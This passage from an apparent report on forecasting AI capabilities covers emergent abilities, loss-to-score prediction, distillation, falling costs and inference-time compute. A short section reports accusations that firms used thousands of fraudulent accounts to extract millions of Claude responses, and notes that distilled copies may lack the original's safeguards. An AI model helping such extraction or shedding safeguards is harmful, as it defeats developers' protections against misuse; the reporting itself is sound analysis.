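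Leaks probably don't explain most of the recent progress. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, which tests whether they can write large software packages from scratch.

### Which scores compute still predicted

Zhang and colleagues found a stable relation between pretraining compute and the best scores on four tests: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They later evaluated 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026, and nearly all of the new scores on these tests still fell below the old curves. Hard mathematics was the main exception to this stability, and the relation for instruction following had also drifted in the earliest comparison.

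Post-training explains much of the difference. It raises scores far more in mathematics than on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, so developers could improve mathematics scores through better post-training without increasing pretraining compute. A curve fitted in 2024 could not account for methods developed later.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the near-best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics over the period they studied, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size constant but not compute. Newer small models have usually trained on far more text, so overtraining probably accounts for part of both increases.

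The leaderboard's scoring method may also matter. On the four stable tests, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, without letting the model write out its reasoning. On the mathematics and instruction-following tests, the model had to write a full answer. Improvements in written reasoning could therefore raise the mathematics score but hardly affect the four stable ones. At 10²⁴ FLOP the GPQA curve reaches only 42%, while commercial models that reason before answering exceed 90%. Forecasters should not treat the curve as a limit on what such models can do.

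### The dispute over sudden abilities

All these methods work only once a score has started to change. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases where scores stayed near zero or at the level of guessing, then rose sharply as models grew. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

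Arithmetic was the best-known example. On a set of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used for the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while the largest models clearly beat chance.

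The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was to blame, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with GPT-3's basic design and about eight times its compute. A forecaster who trusted the earlier explanation would have wrongly expected that more compute would not help.

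Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is several tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, then

accuracy ≈ p^(number of tokens)

If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. On a test with 100 questions, a model with p = 0.3 would probably score zero, and someone looking at the graph would think it could not do the task at all. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which is not strictly true, but it reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

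"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of as right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. Under the original strict scoring, tests with many more questions showed that even the smallest models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules, which either required an exact match or gave a single mark for the right option.

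Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They had found that the probability that models gave to the right answers on six tasks improved even while accuracy was flat, but that did not let them predict at what scale accuracy would rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, whatever the model's size. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the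 probability of the correct option showed the same threshold, although it is a continuous measure.

The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues don't count this as progress on the task, because a model that knows nothing can improve its score by spreading its probability more evenly over the options.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes another kind of jump. Small models trained to add numbers, differing only in their random starting point, fell into two groups when tested on longer sums than those in training. One group had learned a method that worked on the longer sums, and the other had not. A continuous measure of error still showed two groups. In such a case, the average over many training runs could rise smoothly even though no single run would.

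*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows gradual improvement. For a forecaster, this question is mostly about terminology. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with one wrong digit, so usefulness can jump even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. The finer measure is valuable because it can help forecasters anticipate the jump. A score of zero under a strict scoring rule is very weak evidence that the next model will also fail.

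Scores on easier benchmarks can sometimes be used to forecast harder abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with the standard benchmark scores of 77 open models. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the method requires the new model's scores on easier tests. If the model does not exist yet, forecasters have to predict those scores first, and the compute needed to reach a given score differed between model families.

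### Why predictable loss does not give predictable scores

Pretraining loss would avoid this problem if it reliably predicted test scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score on multiple-choice tests. The model first gives the correct answer a probability among everything it could write. The scorer then rescales the probabilities of only the listed options to add up to one. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

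At the first step, training compute correlated strongly with the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, this fell to about 40% of questions. Converting the result into right and wrong answers weakened the relation further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 but a wrong option 0.05, so it answers incorrectly even though the probability of the correct answer has doubled. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and pretraining loss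 does not contain that information. The Brier score had made some of the earlier jumps disappear, but it did not restore predictability here because it also depends on the wrong options.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The trend could also depend on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options.

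Loss predicts performance especially poorly when the models have little in common. Du and colleagues had kept the training text and design fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with different post-training. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores on six hard tests, where 1 would mean that loss and scores ranked the models in the same order.

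Patel and colleagues got better results by measuring how well each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions to the test problems. A combination of such measures reached a correlation of 0.81, even on tests they had not used to choose the combination. In a separate experiment, using measures of this kind early in a training run roughly halved the error in predicting later scores across an 18-fold increase in compute. Developers can use this method during training, but outsiders usually can't because it requires running the model and seeing its token probabilities.

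## 2023 to 2026: distillation makes capability cheap to copy

Forecasters who predict a model's capability from its training compute assume that the model learned everything from that compute. In distillation, a model (the student) trains on the outputs of another model (the teacher), so it also benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. A forecaster who knows only the student's size and training compute will usually underestimate its capability.

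### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes training a "student" network to match the probabilities that an already trained network gives to each category of image or sound. In ordinary training, a network learns only from the correct category, but the probabilities of the wrong categories are informative too. A trained network may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. By matching these probabilities, the student also learns which things resemble each other.

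A good teacher is often so confident that the small probabilities are too close to zero to affect the student. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened them with a setting called the temperature, T:

probability of a category = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all categories

The scores are the network's raw outputs. Suppose the teacher gives "car" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 5 and "carrot" 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to 1 when it is in use. Its loss has two parts:

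student loss = w × (loss on the correct answer) + (1 − w) × T² × (mismatch with the teacher)

The mismatch is the sum of −p ln q over all categories, where p is the teacher's flattened probability and q is the student's. A higher temperature weakens the corrections from this part, and the factor T² compensates. Results were generally best with a small w, so the student learned mostly from the teacher.

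On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned from the large network's probabilities how much each image of another digit looked like a 3.

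For a language model, the categories are the tokens that could come next. After "She poured herself a cup of", the training text might continue with "tea", and ordinary training then raises only the probability of "tea". A teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been about as likely and "gravel" very unlikely. The student learns more from each token, so it often needs less text.

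### Learning from a teacher's written answers

Outsiders usually can't see all of a commercial model's probabilities, but they can collect its answers and train a student model to predict that text with the standard language-modeling loss. The imitation models of 2023 were trained this way and mostly copied ChatGPT's style. Two years later, developers got much better results by training stronger student models on long, worked solutions from reasoning models.

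The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3 and improved through reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them. These models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

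DeepSeek also trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32-billion-parameter distilled student, directly with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the distilled student scored 72.6% and the directly trained model scored 47.0%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
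| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because both 32-billion-parameter models had the same base and DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023. The directly trained model was also trained extensively, with over 5 million attempts (more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each), while the student went through 800,000 examples two or three times.

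The difference probably comes from how much a model learns from each solution. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a correct solution on its own, and after thousands of tokens it learns little more than whether its final answer was right. In distillation, the student gets a complete solution and a correction at every token. Small models seem able to carry out reasoning that they would struggle to discover. Reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, but an R1 student of the same size reached 55.5%. The two started from different versions of Qwen, so distillation may account for only part of the gap.

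The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher model, R1. DeepSeek estimated that this training cost $294,000 in chip rental, on top of the much larger cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

### What the student does not inherit

The smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2, and scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. It also had a higher rating than GPT-4o on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes it as better than the best closed models, but it was 16 points behind GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA, where guessing gets 25%, and scored about half as much as GPT-4o on the programming test LiveCodeBench. A forecaster who saw only the AIME score would have badly overestimated this model.

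Li's findings on factual recall help explain this, because GPQA requires facts as well as reasoning, and a small model can store relatively few facts. Even the 32-billion-parameter student trailed its teacher by more on GPQA than on either mathematics test.

A student may also lack the teacher's restrictions on harmful use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built by copying a competitor's model without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because someone who wants Claude's programming skill has no reason to collect examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon.

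Distillation is also a poor way to advance the state of the art. DeepSeek concluded that doing so might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore affects forecasts of when a capability will spread more than forecasts of when it will first appear.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied the version of distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's pretraining loss to within about 1% from the student's size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's loss.

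Distillation gives a student model of a given size a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of text or compute, and this limit is higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training catches up and can overtake distillation, because with enough text it reaches the best loss the model's size allows, while a distilled student is still limited by its teacher's quality.

The result also depends on who pays for the teacher. With the usual approximations, the total compute is

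6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives the better model for the same total compute. Distillation can give the better model if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. Large AI companies usually meet this condition because they train a large model anyway.

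Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for a small student to match, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of a better teacher. When the compute budget has to cover the teacher as well as the student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that every improvement in the largest models will carry over directly to small ones.

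These experiments measured loss on web text, and the largest student was small by current standards, so they don't show how well reasoning transfers through written solutions. DeepSeek's result doesn't contradict them, because DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, not with more pretraining.

### Compute that doesn't appear in the student's budget

Suppose a company distills a 7-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, using Llama 3 70B as the teacher. By the usual rule, training the student takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Running the teacher over the same text takes another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much. Meta paid to train the teacher, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 190 times the student's training compute.

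The gap can be even larger when the student learns from written answers. DeepSeek cut off its training examples at 32,768 tokens. Even if all 800,000 examples had been that long and the 32-billion-parameter student had trained on them three times, this stage would have taken about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Any company with access to the examples and the open base model could have afforded it.

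Judging what a developer can offer by its own compute therefore leads to underestimates, especially if the developer can learn from a stronger model. Laws that regulate models above a threshold of training compute have the same problem. Compute is a better guide to which developer will reach a new capability first, because the first to get there has no stronger model to copy.

### How fast a capability gets cheaper

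The price of a capability when it first appears is a poor guide to its later price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

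In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA cost about 30 cents a question. (Roodman and Bye identify the model as o3, but the release date they give is o3-mini's.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost of answering a million such questions would have fallen from about $300,000 to about $400.

Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. At first they fall 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. So a forecaster who dismisses a newly demonstrated capability as too expensive does so just before its price falls most steeply.

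Recent competition between OpenAI and Anthropic fits this explanation. In July, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the company's overall index, at about a third of the cost (*GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest score, at about 40% of the cost per task.

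Distillation is only one cause of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices have fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of eight or nine for everything else. That includes distillation, overtraining, better training data, more efficient ways of running models and lower profit margins. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, added that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the fall.

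Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used fewer tokens than any other system on Artificial Analysis's programming index. The cost of a finished task is therefore a better measure for forecasters than the price per token.

A model family's scores and prices don't show whether its smaller models were distilled, although Anthropic says the leading companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 points, while Terra scored 55 at about half of Sol's cost per task and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth. OpenAI could have produced this range through distillation or through ordinary training of smaller models.

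The 13-fold figure also averages very different cases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 24.5-fold a year for the mathematics test MATH-500 but only about 3-fold for AIME 2024. Another estimate it cites, for token prices, ranges from 10- to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. These estimates all concern benchmark questions. Real work also involves failed attempts and people who check the results, and those costs may fall more slowly.

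### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall. This was true on several measures, including GPQA, MMLU and Chatbot Arena votes. Larger open models can be closer to the best because they don't have to fit on one card. In late 2026, the best of these larger models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the leading commercial models.

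The lag on these tests may understate the real lag. Chatbot Arena voters partly reward style, which students copy easily. A student can also beat a larger model on some tests but not on others, as the smallest R1 student did against GPT-4o. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released.

Even with a short lag, open models may not take most of the customers. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies also keep making each level of performance cheaper. An open model that catches up with last year's best commercial model has to compete with this year's price for the same performance.

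### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the company made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and says the technique considerably shortens their development time and reduces their training costs. It also alleges that DeepSeek used American models to train both V3 and R1. If so, R1 was itself trained by distillation, as well as being used to train other models.

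*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replies to the accusation against Alibaba. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba itself had not responded to the newspaper. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to competitors using it on Claude in violation of its terms of service.

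Forecasters need to know how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't answer this question. The 16 million exchanges are enough to matter, since they are 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. But the agencies describe billions of tokens in total, while DeepSeek-V3 alone trained on about 15 trillion. Copied answers therefore can't have replaced most of the pretraining, though they could still have contributed a lot to post-training.

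DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for much of R1's ability. An early version, R1-Zero, was given no worked solutions after pretraining, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. That model couldn't have learned from o1's answers, but it scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Neither experiment rules out that the pretraining text included outputs from other American models.

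At least one Chinese company seems to have believed that distillation would save time. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If American companies block unauthorized distillation, open models could fall further behind than their past lag suggests.

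## 2024 to 2026: inference-time compute weakens training compute as a guide

A distilled model performs better than its own training compute suggests, because a larger model did some of the learning beforehand. Models can also perform better after training by using more compute when they answer. Both effects caused problems for forecasters, who by then relied on training compute more than on any other input.

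Forecasters had good reasons to rely on training compute. Unlike the parameter count, it rises with overtraining and isn't inflated by a sparse model's inactive parameters. It wasn't perfect, since Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher with about the same compute. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, and each generation was much better than the last. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, cites an estimate that pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. A forecaster could extend that trend, check it against chip orders and get a fair idea of when the next big improvement would come.

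Training compute is a reliable guide to capability only if models use about the same amount of inference-time compute for each answer. A model that writes 100 times as many tokens before it answers uses about 100 times as much. Few forecasts before 2024 accounted for this difference.

### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them is right is

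1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A programmer who can run every attempt against a reliable set of tests will therefore find a working solution 92% of the time, while someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to pick an attempt at random and will be right 5% of the time.

Voting, in which the system returns the most common answer, needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. About two or three of the 50 attempts will be right, which may be enough if the wrong answers are all different. If the model instead makes the same mistake a fifth of the time, that wrong answer gets about ten votes and beats the right one.

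Real attempts are also not independent, because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. Even if they were, a very low success rate would take many attempts to make up for. At 0.1% per attempt, 50 attempts would give only a 5% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives an example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems and a limit of 50 submissions for each. A specially trained model wrote many candidate programs per problem, then chose 50 using the contest's public test cases, test cases of its own and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Choosing at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold,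 with the contest's own grader checking the programs in place of any selection method.

### Exchanging training for thinking

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for better uses of the extra compute than repeating the same attempt. The experiments tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 competition mathematics problems. In some, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In others, a second model scored each step of a solution, and the system continued only the promising partial solutions.

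The best method depended on how hard the problem was for that model. Easy problems gained most from revision, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, because the model might have to find a different approach. Snell and colleagues could do better with 64 samples, by choosing the mixture according to difficulty, than by generating 256 independent answers and letting a checker pick one. Revision still needed a checker, because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

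They then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered once. If the larger model has M times the parameters and trains on the same text, it costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. For the same total compute, the smaller model can multiply the compute it uses for answering by

M + 3 × (training tokens / tokens generated in use) × (M − 1)

If the smaller model will generate 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, it can use about 258 times its normal inference-time compute. At 22 tokens for every training token, it can use only about 16 times the normal amount. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems under light use, while the larger model tended to do better under heavy use. On the hardest problems, extra inference-time compute helped very little.

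The comparison slightly favors the smaller model, because the larger one got no extra attempts and the total leaves out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. Existing models were also bad at revising and checking answers, so Snell and colleagues had to train theirs to do both. Still, by August 2024 there was evidence that a ranking by training compute could be wrong by a factor of 14, at least for problems that the smaller model sometimes solved. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), which compared eight open models, also found that no single method always wins, but that the best available result keeps improving as the inference budget grows.

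### o1 and the longer chain of thought

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. It writes a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning trained it to identify its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

The o1 announcement included two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one plotted against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as compute increased on a logarithmic scale. In the second graph, 100 times more compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or around nine points for each doubling. Anyone reporting an AIME score for o1 therefore also had to report how much compute the model used to answer.

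| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 answers | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA, physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA, chemistry questions | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA, biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points, so extra compute did little for a model without the right training. o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. The gain was much smaller in biology than in physics, perhaps because the biology questions depend more on facts. Snell and colleagues had chosen mathematics because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

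In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the two sources of improvement by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model it was probably built from. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better when both gave answers of the same length. Most of its gain came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, so a ranking by training compute would barely distinguish them from their predecessors.

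### The "wall" of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that the GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its strategy. TechCrunch wrote about diminishing returns eleven days later, and people were soon saying that scaling had hit a wall.

The reports were largely right about pretraining. Ord accepts that models substantially larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains in practical usefulness, and suggests that a shortage of good text was one cause. The internet still held about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4 had trained on, but much of it was poor. GPT-4.5, released the following February, fits this pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster". According to Epoch AI,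 most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more, but Behemoth did not clearly beat its competitors.

None of this contradicts the scaling laws, which predict loss. Pretraining loss could keep falling on schedule while users noticed less and less difference.

But a slowdown in pretraining was a poor reason to expect a slowdown in capability. By November, o1 had been out for two months, and its graphs showed that developers could improve models by using compute outside pretraining. Readers who concluded that month that progress was ending saw a counterexample about six weeks later.

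### o3 and the price of a score

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of small visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

On December 20, 2024 ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles:

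| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the extra compute went into more attempts. Using about 170 times as much compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24% to 12.5%. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

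The token counts never changed, but the dollar figures are much less certain because o3 had no price yet. ARC Prize first estimated that the expensive version cost about $3,000 a puzzle. By April 2025, the estimate had risen to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current estimate of $4,560 assumes the price of a later model, o3-pro.

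OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the o3 available to customers from April 2025 was a different model. The preview's 87.5% score was therefore evidence of what was possible, but a bad guide to the performance of any model customers could buy.

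ARC Prize argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's results, and concluded that further progress would depend on new ideas. GPT-4o's AIME score rose only slightly with voting, which supports the first claim. ARC Prize could only guess how o3 worked, but suspected that it searched through many possible chains of thought, guided by a model that evaluated them. ARC Prize also began requiring every reported result to include its cost.

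### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. If OpenAI had followed its old pattern, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer.

Epoch AI explains the reversal with rough numbers. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, for instance $200 million and $2 million. With the new methods for reasoning models, a developer could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training problems. A smaller model was quicker to improve, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

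Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks, regardless of what users thought of its conversation. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

But the estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI also reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments. The company's spending on research and development compute, which includes those experiments, was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, and the company's total compute would have correctly indicated an improvement, while the final run's compute did not. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear which model the compute should be counted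 toward.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, so post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining and no longer be a way to save compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced GPT-6 in September 2026 and credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it.

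### One model, two scores

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. The puzzles are "solvable by humans" in this sense, which doesn't imply that a typical person would solve them all. The public release of o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Much smaller systems caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition, whose entries run offline under strict compute limits, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. More compute is unlikely to explain most of that rise.

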